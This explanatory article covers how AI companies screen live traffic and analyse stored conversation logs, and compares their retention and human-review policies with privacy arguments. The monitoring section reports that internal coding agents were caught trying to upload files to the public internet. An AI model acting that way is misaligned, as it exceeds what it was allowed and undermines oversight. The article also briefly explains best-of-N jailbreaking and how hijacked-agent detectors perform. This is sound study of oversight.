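# Safety analysis of stored AI conversation logs, and whether it needs stricter limits than live screening

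## How live screening and later analysis of stored logs work

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, monitor them for misuse, such as requests for help with fraud, hacking or a biological weapon. They also look for dangerous behaviour by the models themselves. This has become a larger worry since models began to work as agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with software tools and can do damage nobody asked for.

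Safety monitoring happens both during an exchange and after it. A live classifier is an automated system that scores a request or reply as the service processes it, and can block or flag it. A stored log is the saved record of a conversation or an agent's run, including prompts, replies, tool calls and account data. Retrospective analysis is any search or review of stored logs after the exchange ends, whether by software or by people.

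Live screening usually checks an exchange once. A stored log can later be used to answer questions that nobody had in mind when the user typed, and staff, courts or thieves may gain access to it for as long as it exists. Some people conclude that companies should face stricter limits on analysing logs than on screening live traffic. Others reply that the worst misuse can be detected only in the logs, so extra limits would protect the people responsible for it. A third group would let software analyse the logs but bar the company's staff from reading them.

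### One request, from prompt to deletion

Suppose a graduate student asks a chatbot how a certain nerve toxin acts on the body. The service passes the prompt to the model and also to one or more classifiers, programs that score how likely a prompt or reply is to break a particular rule. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of its own model, Claude. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once during a conversation, each checking for one kind of harm.

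The company sets a threshold for the score, and the reply goes out as normal if the score is below it. Above the threshold, the company has options short of refusal. Anthropic can steer the reply away from harm by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's words. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply altogether. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, may briefly delay the reply while it runs further checks, according to its *Safety checks*, a guide for software developers. The text starts to appear only if the checks pass, so the student may just notice a wait. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice about such a check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation, and it tells users how to report a mistaken block.

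OpenAI can also use the scores to restrict accounts. When an organisation that builds on OpenAI's models repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5. Organisations can attach a "safety identifier", a stable code for one end user, to each request so that OpenAI can block that person without blocking the rest of the organisation.

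Services differ in what they log and when. Google Cloud, which sells access to models from Google and other companies, uses two designs. For most of its generative AI services, a classifier runs first, and Google may log a customer's prompts for abuse monitoring only if the classifier detects something suspicious. For models it designates "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Google logs every prompt and reply, then runs classifiers and other investigative tools over the logged data. If the student's question scored low, it would be in the abuse log only under the second design.

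A flag may lead to human review. When Microsoft's algorithms find signs of abuse in the use of the models it hosts, they may select a sample of the customer's prompts and replies for review. Software reviews the sample by default, and human reviewers follow where necessary. They can open only material that the system has already flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern, and they retrieve it one request at a time. The company deletes the log at the end of the retention period, which is 30 or 90 days in Google's two designs, unless an exception applies. For example, under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a 2026 policy for Anthropic's most capable models, the company can keep a record past the normal date if it has been flagged or the law requires it.

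### Thresholds and false positives

The student's question and a poisoner's question may share most of their words, so their scores will overlap. A low threshold catches more poisoners but also stops more students, while a high one lets more of both through. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and only a better classifier reduces both.

Rarity makes the trade worse than it looks. Let *p* be the share of traffic that really breaks the rules, *r* the share of that traffic which the classifier catches, and *f* the false positive rate, the share of harmless traffic which it wrongly flags. The proportion of flags that are correct, called precision, is then

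precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is very small, the term with *f* is much larger than the rest. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the false positive rate is also 0.1%. In a million items, a classifier that catches every violation will flag 1,000 real violations and 999 false ones, so about half its flags are wrong. In that paper's own field, though, expert reviewers usually found that the false positives were borderline content, and few were plainly innocent.

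Real detectors do worse than this. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested systems meant to detect when an outsider has taken over an AI agent. Given one attacked run and one normal run picked at random, one of the detectors ranked the attacked run higher about 88% of the time. But when 2% of runs were attacks and the threshold was set to catch four attacks in five, that detector produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At an attack rate of 0.1%, the estimated precision fell to 0.4%, or roughly 250 false alerts for each true one. Precision also depended on the type of harmless run. At the 2% rate, it was 11.7% against ordinary harmless runs and 3.9% against harmless runs chosen because they were hard to tell from attacks.

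*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that companies usually set the alert threshold according to how many flags their reviewers can handle, rather than aiming for a chosen precision. In earlier work that the paper discusses, people could review only 2% of an agent's runs. Coarse scores also limit how low the false positive rate can go. If a monitor gives its top score to 1% of harmless runs, any threshold that flags anything will have a false positive rate of at least 1%.

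Live screening must also be fast. Checking every exchange with a large model would catch more, but users would wait longer and the company would pay for the extra computation. The usual solution is a cascade, in which a check that needs little computation runs on every exchange and a more intensive one runs only on the doubtful cases. In the system that Anthropic describes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the first check is a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system as a whole refuses 0.05%, or 50 of every 100,000 requests. That figure includes any justified refusals, so the rate of wrongful refusals can be no higher. The cascade adds 3.5% to the computation required, compared with 150% for an earlier design that ran a full classifier on every exchange. Google's *Building Production-Ready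 Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies a variant with two thresholds, in which the probe handles the clear cases at either end and a language model that needs more computation handles the scores in between.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the company's defences against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, says that classifiers run on stored logs can outperform live ones because nobody is waiting for the result. Better classifiers produce fewer false positives, which counts in favour of retrospective analysis. But a false positive in live screening denies a student an answer, while one in the logs may lead to a stranger reading the student's whole conversation, possibly without the student ever finding out.

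### Four kinds of retrospective analysis

The narrowest kind of later analysis is the investigation of an account that has already been flagged, so there are grounds for suspicion before anybody opens the log. Investigators at Anthropic compare signs of abuse, such as a sudden spike in activity, with normal account use and check them against outside sources such as industry reports. If they confirm the suspicion, the company can warn the user or close the account.

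Linking activity across requests and accounts starts from a wider pool of exchanges. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers. A single click doesn't show which, so a classifier that scores one exchange at a time can't tell them apart. Their method, which Anthropic described in 2025, has a language model compress each exchange into a summary of a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), so that hundreds of summaries, usually all from the same user, fit into one further request. The model then writes a report that describes the overall pattern, assigns it a level of harm and cites the supporting exchanges. A human reviewer reads the report and,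 if it looks serious, the cited exchanges and a random sample of others.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) argues that sophisticated misuse can spread over several sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange and discarding it at once is not enough. The company's new system for business customers runs automated analysis on a "rolling window" of recent traffic and looks for signs of stolen passwords or keys, among other things. The argument is sound on this point, because software can't compare a request with last week's if last week's records have been deleted. But the software also goes through the records of everyone in the window, nearly all of whom have done nothing suspicious.

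A company may also re-scan old logs with a newer model or a new question. Suppose it learns in June of a fraud scheme that its classifiers did not recognise in May. If it kept the May logs, it can search them for other people who ran the scheme instead of only watching for new attempts. Critics are most troubled that the grounds for such a search arise after the conversation, because a user cannot know in advance what the company will later treat as suspect. Companies also test safeguards against past events. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, OpenAI concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards it then had on its public products would have prevented the incident.

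Aggregate analysis is used to study groups and trends. Anthropic's tool Clio sorts conversations into clusters by topic, and the company has used this kind of analysis to study, for example, how talking to Claude affects people emotionally. Sumers and colleagues contrast Clio, which gives a broad view across many users, with their own summaries, which examine one user in depth and are only for the team that enforces the rules. The output of aggregate analysis describes groups, but software still has to process each conversation that goes into a cluster.

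### A difference of degree

These practices don't divide cleanly into live screening and later analysis. OpenAI's seven-day rule acts on requests as they arrive, but it depends on the company storing earlier scores. Microsoft lets approved customers turn off the storage of prompts for human review, but may still run automated review on their traffic as it arrives. For GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, OpenAI monitors "asynchronously" for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers or users intend. The check runs alongside the work or shortly behind it, without holding it up.

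The monitoring of OpenAI's internal coding agents, which its employees use to write software, falls in the same middle ground. In a March 2026 post, *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*, OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of that traffic; the rest came mainly from bespoke or local setups. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models at the time. It received the full record of a session, including what the agent saw, its actions and tool calls, and its reasoning text. More serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The monitor had caught agents trying to upload files to the public internet, but had caught no sabotage. Review within half an hour can't stop a file that has already gone out, but it can be early enough to stop the agent from uploading more that afternoon. A rule limiting the analysis of "stored" logs would need to specify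 whether it covers such a system.

### User conversations and a company's own transcripts

Those coding sessions also differ from the student's chat in whose words they contain. User conversations come from people outside the company, who may have confided an illness, a legal problem or an employer's secrets. A company's own transcripts come from tests that its staff or contractors set up, often with invented users, and from agents doing the company's work. Searching these transcripts intrudes much less on privacy, but it still intrudes somewhat, because logs of internal agents contain employees' messages, and an agent that works on customer data will leave some of it in the record.

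Records of customer use and internal use easily get mixed. Sumers and colleagues checked their summaries for accuracy against the original text of both real customers' use and internal red-teaming, in which staff play the attacker. They used the same method for both, but only the customer records contained the words of people outside the company. Good results from monitoring internal agents are evidence that the technique works, but not that a company should use it on its customers' chats.

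### Stricter in what respect?

"Stricter limits" can mean at least four things, and a company may be strict about one and loose about another. Limits can restrict who searches the logs. Under Anthropic's new system for businesses, flags can go to the customer's own staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Limits can also restrict the reasons for a search. Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, which shows eligible business customers when an employee has viewed their content, uses a closed list of reasons, such as a safety investigation or an incident affecting the customer. Finally, limits can restrict how long logs are kept or what they are used for. Google Cloud, for example, rules out using its abuse logs to train models.

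Whether automated processing counts as a search also matters. Anthropic's access records cover only human viewing, so an empty record means that no employee has looked at a customer's logs, but automated systems may have processed every line. An empty record will reassure people who object to being read by another person. It won't reassure those who worry about what a company can work out about them and then do, because for them limiting staff access alone leaves most of the problem in place.

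## What AI companies keep, for how long, and who can read it

A company can search only the logs it still has. Storage rules differ between companies, but they differ more by type of customer. Companies usually keep logs from personal accounts the longest and let the most people read them, while a large business can sometimes arrange for almost nothing to be stored.

### Personal accounts

King, Klyman and colleagues, in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the rules for the chatbots of six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They did not cover xAI, which makes Grok. They collected 28 documents by taking each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, following its links, and opening an account with each chatbot to find whatever else a new user would see. They sorted the provisions by hand because they worried that language models would make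 errors. They mostly used categories from California's privacy law, and a second team member reviewed each person's work.

All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default. Amazon's written policies did not mention this, but a notice in its chatbot did. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI generally kept chats indefinitely, while Anthropic, Google and Microsoft deleted them after a time. But every company seemed to keep at least some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

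Google kept conversations with Gemini, its chatbot, for 18 months unless the user chose three or 36 months. If a human reviewer had seen a chat, Google detached it from the user's account and kept it for three years. Meta set no fixed period and said it would keep information only for as long as it needed it to provide its products, obey the law or protect its own or others' interests. After changing its policy in autumn 2025, Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise.

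The study examined companies' written policies, which may differ from their practices and are often revised. Its figures for Google, Meta and Microsoft are now a year and a half old. The researchers' concern about what companies can infer from conversations is less likely to become outdated. In Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), King gives the example of a user who asks for heart-friendly recipes. The company could infer that the user has a health problem, and the user might start to see advertisements for medication.

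As of December 2026, OpenAI keeps a ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then removes it from its systems within 30 days. It may keep a chat longer for security or legal reasons, which have included a court order. Deletion also has no effect on a chat that OpenAI has already de-identified (stripped of names and other identifying details) and separated from the account. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a file that the user has saved separately remains after the chat is deleted, and the user must delete it separately. OpenAI may keep "temporary" chats, which stay out of the user's history and out of training, for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

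OpenAI allows authorised staff and outside service providers to read users' content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Users can opt out of only the last. Safety reviewers can therefore still read the chats of someone who has turned off training, even though that person may reasonably believe that nobody will.

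### The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

Human reviewers read many conversations to help improve models. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors looked for faults such as flattery or the chatbot talking as if it were human. They could not see usernames. However, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) explained that they could see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes showed the person's past uses of ChatGPT and where in the world they might live.

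Days later, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, and that OpenAI therefore misled people about how private their conversations were.

OpenAI responded to the main charge before Cox's report appeared. It said it uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information before reviewers see a prompt, and it acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. On its page about the filter, OpenAI warns that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. Cox's outlet, 404 Media, also asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page.

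OpenAI can reasonably argue that it disclosed human review. King and colleagues found that its May 2025 policies already discussed human review for training and told users not to enter personal information they wouldn't want others to see. But the researchers had to read six OpenAI documents to work out its rules, which few users will do. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably have no idea a contractor is analysing their conversations. In Europe, OpenAI may also have to show that it told people at the right time. Constantin points to a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company must inform people when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual reader could identify them.

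Other AI companies also use human reviewers, as OpenAI does. Anthropic confirmed that it uses them for users whose settings allow it, and said that it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats. Contract workers for Meta told reporters that they routinely had access to identifying information. King and colleagues note that the reporters identified at least one person from the chats.

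Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes Project Lily as entirely separate from the teams that look for threats of harm or self-harm. A law that restricted only safety analysis of logs would therefore not have stopped these contractors from reading chats. Purpose limitation, the rule that a company may not freely use data collected for one stated purpose for another, would at least make the company justify each use separately.

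### Business accounts and the API

Businesses get better terms. OpenAI doesn't use their content to improve its models unless they agree. Administrators of ChatGPT business workspaces can decide how long to keep conversations. The minimum is 90 days, according to OpenAI's listing in the app directory of Slack, a workplace messaging service.

Many businesses use models through an API, an interface that lets their own software send prompts and receive replies. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days. The logs contain prompts, replies and metadata such as classifier outputs, according to OpenAI documentation quoted by IntuitionLabs, a vendor that publishes guides for life-science companies. The stored logs therefore include results from live classifiers. OpenAI may keep the logs longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its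 services or other people from harm.

Anthropic's standard retention period for API customers is 30 days, the same as the shorter of Google Cloud's two periods. Some of Microsoft's large customers have been able to apply for modified abuse monitoring since at least 2024, according to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*.

| Use | Normal retention | What can last longer, including flagged content and classifier scores | Human review |
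|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Until the user deletes the chat; up to 30 days for temporary chats | Deleted chats for up to 30 days; de-identified chats, and chats needed for security or legal reasons, for longer | Staff and contractors, for abuse, support, legal matters and (unless the user opts out) model improvement |
| ChatGPT, business workspaces | The customer decides, with a 90-day minimum | Deleted chats for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires | Not for model improvement by default |
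| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days, including classifier scores | Logs needed to meet a legal duty or protect against harm | Not for model improvement by default |
| Claude, personal (2025) | 30 days, or five years if the user allows training | With the Fable models, chats under safety investigation or legal hold | For model improvement, if the user's settings allow |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, business and API | At least 30 days by default | Flagged content, and content under safety investigation or legal hold | Approved reviewers, for example after a flag |
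| Gemini, personal (May 2025) | 18 months, or three or 36 months by choice | Chats seen by reviewers: three years, detached from the account | Some saved chats |
| Meta AI (May 2025) | As long as Meta needs it | No fixed limit | Contract workers |

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which a company does not keep prompts and replies after processing the request. Companies offer it to approved business and API customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, OpenAI's version does not cover personal ChatGPT plans, even paid ones. Live classifiers still run under ZDR, but the company cannot search the content later.

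OpenAI offers API customers two main ways to limit what it keeps. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps the customer's content out of the abuse logs. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) does the same and also overrides any instruction from the customer's software to store a reply. Both apply to "customer content", which may not include a classifier's scores, so a customer who wants OpenAI to discard those too would be wise to get that in writing.

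Zero data retention (ZDR) agreements have other exceptions. Some features have to store data to work, so customers who use them leave records behind even under a ZDR agreement. At Anthropic, these features include the Files API, which holds uploaded documents, and the Batch API, which processes large sets of requests. OpenAI also reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for particular customers.

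The strictest exception to zero data retention (ZDR) concerns child sexual abuse material. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent material of this kind, so it keeps any image flagged as possible abuse material for manual review and reporting. If a clinic's software sends a medical photograph of a child and the classifier flags it by mistake, an OpenAI reviewer may look at the image even though the clinic's contract promised zero retention.

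### Anthropic's 30-day rule and its partial reversal

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of all prompts and replies for its most capable models, then Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The rule applied on every platform, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it overrode zero data retention (ZDR). Businesses could keep ZDR for older models but had to turn on retention wherever they used the new ones. Personal accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored those conversations.

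Anthropic mainly wanted the logs to catch attacks spread over many requests, such as "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. It also mentioned state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. These threats don't all justify the same storage period. A few hours of logs would be enough to expose an attacker who sends hundreds of near-identical prompts in one sitting, but a spy may work over weeks. Anthropic doesn't explain in its policy why the period is 30 days rather than ten or 90.

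In a risk report that Axios quoted in August, the company expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and saw a real danger of losing business, especially if competitors did not follow. They did not, and that same month OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect patterns across requests without giving OpenAI access to the content.

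By then Anthropic's customers were objecting. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft had restricted its own internal use. Willing says that storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That overstates the GDPR, which allows a company to store data for 30 days if it has a lawful basis and a need. But storage is still a problem for a law firm that has promised its clients to keep their documents away from third parties.

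Anthropic said it had discussed the matter with more than 100 business customers. It reported that most understood the safety argument, but many still found the models hard to use under the rule. It added that misuse involving stolen customer credentials was hard to detect without monitoring traffic, and denied wanting the data for training.

Anthropic changed the policy with Fable 5.1, at the start of September. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would keep monitoring records in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until that system was ready, "eligible customers" could use Fable 5.1 with ZDR. The 30-day rule remained the default, and the exemption did not cover Mythos, which only approved partners can use. Willing's headline therefore overstated the change by saying that Anthropic had dropped the requirement for both Mythos and Fable.

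Data retention remains the default in December. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies it to six models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which joined the list on 9 November. Eligible customers may use the three Fable models under zero data retention (ZDR), but only for internal business applications and for a limited time, and Anthropic can withdraw this permission. Everyone else has to turn on retention. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that requests to these models from a workspace without retention return an error unless Anthropic has expressly authorised ZDR for that customer. Turning retention on affects only later requests.

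The June policy stated that Anthropic would keep data "for 30 days", but the current list of models has the looser "at least 30 days". The safety exception to automatic deletion covers flagged content in the June policy and content under a safety investigation in the current list. Since many flags are mistaken, some conversations kept past the limit will belong to customers who did nothing wrong.

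### What outsiders can check

By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the conversations it stores under the 30-day rule. Only a small group of approved reviewers can open one, and only through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it. A "tamper-proof" log records each access, and reviewers cannot alter or suppress the entries.

These promises are more specific than most in the industry's privacy policies, but they leave some things unspecified. The policy gives a flag as only one example of what can lead to human review and doesn't list the others. The notice to customers who turn on retention is broader, since it allows Anthropic to access the data "for safety and security purposes". The promise about tampering covers reviewers but doesn't mention the engineers who run the log.

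Customers can verify some of this. Any developer can send a request from a workspace with retention off and see whether it fails. An eligible business can manage its own encryption keys and check Anthropic's access records. But Anthropic produces those records, so they show only the viewings it has logged.

Customers still have to take on trust how many people are approved reviewers, whether the log resists tampering, and whether the data is deleted on time. Anthropic says it regularly tests its security programme but doesn't specify in the policy who does the testing. An independent auditor with access to the systems could check all of these points and publish the results.

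People with personal accounts have less information about who reads their conversations. OpenAI says that it monitors and logs all access to ChatGPT users' content, and that anyone with access must first complete security and privacy training. The log is for OpenAI's own use. The public learned about the hundreds of contractors from leaked documents.

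## The case for stricter limits on searching stored logs

Digital-rights groups, privacy scholars and regulated businesses have called for limits on stored AI conversations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is mainly worried about police access. It compares a chat thread to a handwritten diary and wants AI companies to insist on warrants and reduce the amount of data the police can obtain. Privacy scholars ask whether each new use of a conversation suits the setting in which the user had it. Banks and law firms don't want an AI company's staff reading their clients' papers. These groups seldom compare log searches with live screening, but their concerns support several arguments for treating log searches more strictly.

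### Logs outlast live checks

A live classifier can score a message without storing it. To analyse logs, a company has to keep the messages, and while it has them a hacker may steal them, an employee may misuse them, or a court may order the company to hand them over. Log analysis creates risks that live screening can avoid, so it should face stricter limits.

EFF warns that if a company stores a lot of data about its users, the police and private litigants "will eventually seek it out". Christakis (2026), in Part 2 of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, points out that a stored conversation may reach outsiders through a company's report to the police, a government demand, a lawsuit or a theft. In December 2024, the chatbot provider WotNot exposed over 340,000 private chat logs through an unprotected cloud system, as Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding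 Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Keeping logs for less time limits the damage from a theft. If a company handles 10,000 conversations a day, a thief who copies its logs gets 300,000 conversations under a 30-day limit and 70,000 under a seven-day one.

But live classifiers also leave lasting records. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. A classifier result reveals far less than a transcript, but it can still do harm. Suppose a classifier wrongly marks the graduate student's question about a nerve toxin as dangerous. If the company keeps the result and deletes the question, the student can't show that the question was innocent.

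Many logs would also exist without any safety analysis. ChatGPT keeps personal conversations so that users can return to them, and banning safety searches would not protect those conversations from thieves. Deleting the company's copy may not help either, because chatbot transcripts in court cases the Washington Post reviewed often came from searches of users' own devices, according to its report in the Daily Herald. The argument is strongest for business traffic that a company stores only for safety analysis, as Anthropic did when it overrode ZDR. For personal accounts, it supports deleting chats sooner more than it supports searching them less.

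### Questions that nobody has asked yet

The people who build a live classifier decide in advance what it will look for. With an archive, someone can think of a new question months later and search the logs for the answer, and users can't take that question into account when they type. Each new question should therefore need its own justification.

EFF cites keyword warrants, which police have used to try to make companies identify everyone who typed a particular phrase into a search engine. Christakis describes the chatbot version, a "reverse-prompt warrant" for anyone who entered a given prompt. EFF's examples of sensitive prompts include "how to get abortion pills". Police might become interested in that question only after the law changes, long after a user typed it.

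A company can also change a live classifier overnight. If the classifier is a language model, new instructions may be enough, and users may never hear about them. But the new classifier applies only to later messages, while a new search of stored logs covers messages people have already sent. Investigators want the logs for that same reason, so the argument supports requiring someone to approve each new search first, but not banning new searches altogether.

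Companies can also make some searches of their stored data hard or impossible to run. For years, Google complied with geofence warrants, which demand data on every user who was near a certain place. EFF notes that Google has since made it difficult, if not impossible, for itself to supply location data in bulk.

### Searching people whom nobody suspects

In the United States, police need probable cause to get a search warrant, and the warrant must describe what they are looking for. A company that looks for patterns in a month of logs goes through everyone's conversations before it suspects anyone. The argument is that companies, like the police, should need grounds for suspicion before they search a person's log.

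Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) draw a similar contrast in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, a study of companies that report users to the police unasked. A warrant requires prior suspicion, whereas a company making an unprompted report finds the conversation by its own criteria, which users can learn only from public documents. The researchers read 27 such documents from six US companies. Only OpenAI stated that humans decide whether to report a user, and none of the six disclosed the specific facts that would lead to a report.

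However, live classifiers also check everyone without suspicion, so the lack of suspicion alone does not justify stricter limits on log searches. A better reason is that log searches can reveal more about a person. A classifier that scores one message may detect that somebody asked about antidepressants, while a summary of the same person's last 200 conversations may also reveal a divorce, a debt and the name of an employer. Requiring suspicion makes most sense when a reviewer wants to open one person's log, or when software is about to build a profile of that person. But applying this requirement to software would prevent a company from using Sumers and colleagues' method to find click farms among users it did not already suspect.

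Many regulated businesses accept automated searches. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* argues that they objected to who did the reviewing, not to review itself. Rules limit who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports at many of these businesses, and their own staff already have clearance. Eight members of a risk centre for large US banks worked with Anthropic on the terms. According to the centre's president, Scott DePasquale, they helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". Storage caused problems even when no human read the logs, because businesses that added Anthropic as a data vendor had to notify customers and rework contracts.

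Some lawyers want to rule out storage altogether. Ergun, in *Nothing to Preserve, Nothing to Waive*, argues that a law firm's standing rules on AI should require zero data retention (ZDR) for any system that handles client work. This would protect lawyer-client privilege and, Ergun adds, the firm's commercial position, because a firm whose vendors keep its prompts may be giving away the expertise that sets it apart from its competitors.

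### When the setting changes

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. It describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes, such as confidentiality or consent. Cheon and colleagues explain that changing any one of these creates a different flow, which needs a new justification.

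Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his multiple sclerosis. He is both the sender and the subject of the information, the model is the recipient, and he describes his symptoms to get an answer. A live classifier briefly adds another purpose by checking his message for danger before he gets a reply. If a reviewer opens the log three weeks later, the recipient is a person, the purpose is to decide whether the man broke a rule, and he isn't there to explain himself. If the company uses the log to advertise medication to him, that use is even further removed from the exchange he took part in. If he had asked about his wife's illness, the information would be about her, and she might not know the conversation took place.

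Hospitals keep patients' records for years, and staff review them later to find mistakes. Patients can accept this more easily because the staff owe them confidentiality. AI companies have no such professional duty, as Cheon and colleagues point out, so they would need rules that give users some of the same protection.

It is harder to decide whose norms apply, because a chatbot is not a doctor and, as Cheon and colleagues acknowledge, people have not yet settled on norms for AI conversations. They choose to start from the principle that a conversation serves only to produce a reply and that any other use needs a justification. They still accept detection and review to prevent abuse if the company discloses the scope and standards of both, and they reserve the strictest conditions for reports to the state. Much of the conclusion depends on the choice of comparison, since someone who compared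 chatbots with social media, where companies monitor posts under their own rules, would arrive at weaker limits.

Users' opinions only partly fit the theory of contextual integrity. Tran and colleagues showed 300 US ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which somebody shared their conversations, and varied seven details. People found the sharing more appropriate if they had given informed consent, or if someone had anonymised the data or removed identifying details. It made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising, though both should matter under contextual integrity. The participants may have disliked all the sharing so much that the recipient hardly mattered, and the scenarios did not test a company searching its own logs for safety. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of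 one community's views on such disclosures, found that participants had detailed norms for what the assistant should do with information but less detailed ones for the company behind it.

### Purposes widen over time

A company that stores logs for one purpose can easily use them for another. It may have commercial reasons to do so, and it can rewrite its own policy to allow it. Users therefore need limits in place before the company wants to use the logs in a new way.

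Companies have already widened their use of chats. Stanford University (2025) reported that Anthropic had begun to train on personal conversations unless users opted out. Christakis, in Part 1 of the same study, found that at least two other providers let a single click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button override a user's opt-out for a whole conversation. Companies may next use chats for advertising. *Jen King's Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on Energy and Commerce* warned that large platforms were considering how to make money from chat data in other parts of their businesses. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has helped write a model law, the People-First Chatbot Bill. According to *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the bill's privacy proposals address the use of chat data beyond the conversation itself, including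 for advertising.

But these examples concern training and advertising, and none shows a company using safety logs commercially. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. Unlike a limit on safety searches, purpose limitation would cover advertising, but it would also restrict safety teams. When a company keeps a chat so that the user can return to it, searching that chat for safety is a second purpose, and the company should have to justify it.

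### Chilling effects

People may avoid lawful questions if they think somebody is keeping a record, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Many people ask chatbots questions they would be embarrassed or afraid to ask elsewhere, so logs may deter those who most need an answer. Tech Policy Press' *For Survivors Using Chatbots, Delete Doesn’t Always Mean Deleted* gives the example of an abuse survivor who asks whether the abuser can see their phone records. If the effect is real, companies should limit what they keep and search even if nobody misuses a log.

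The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed mass online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) compared Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after the news. Searches for terms that independent raters had scored as sensitive fell by about 5%. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) noted that the change appeared in the US but not in other countries. It called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration", but described the effect as small but definite.

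Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found a larger fall on Wikipedia. Penney took 48 articles on topics that the US Department of Homeland Security links to terrorism, such as dirty bombs, and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. The analysis fitted separate trends before and after the news:

views = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *dm*

Here *t* is the number of the month, *D* is 0 before the news and 1 after it, and *m* is the number of months since. The coefficient *c* measures the sudden change in views, and *d* measures the change in the trend.

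Views fell immediately by over 30%, or by just under 25% excluding the article on Hamas, whose traffic had jumped during two conflicts in Gaza. Without that article, views also went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000 a month. But traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped that June, so Penney compared the 30 most sensitive articles with others on less worrying subjects.

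| Wikipedia articles | Drop in June 2013 | Drop after correcting for links between successive months |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism (30 most sensitive) | 26% | 25% |
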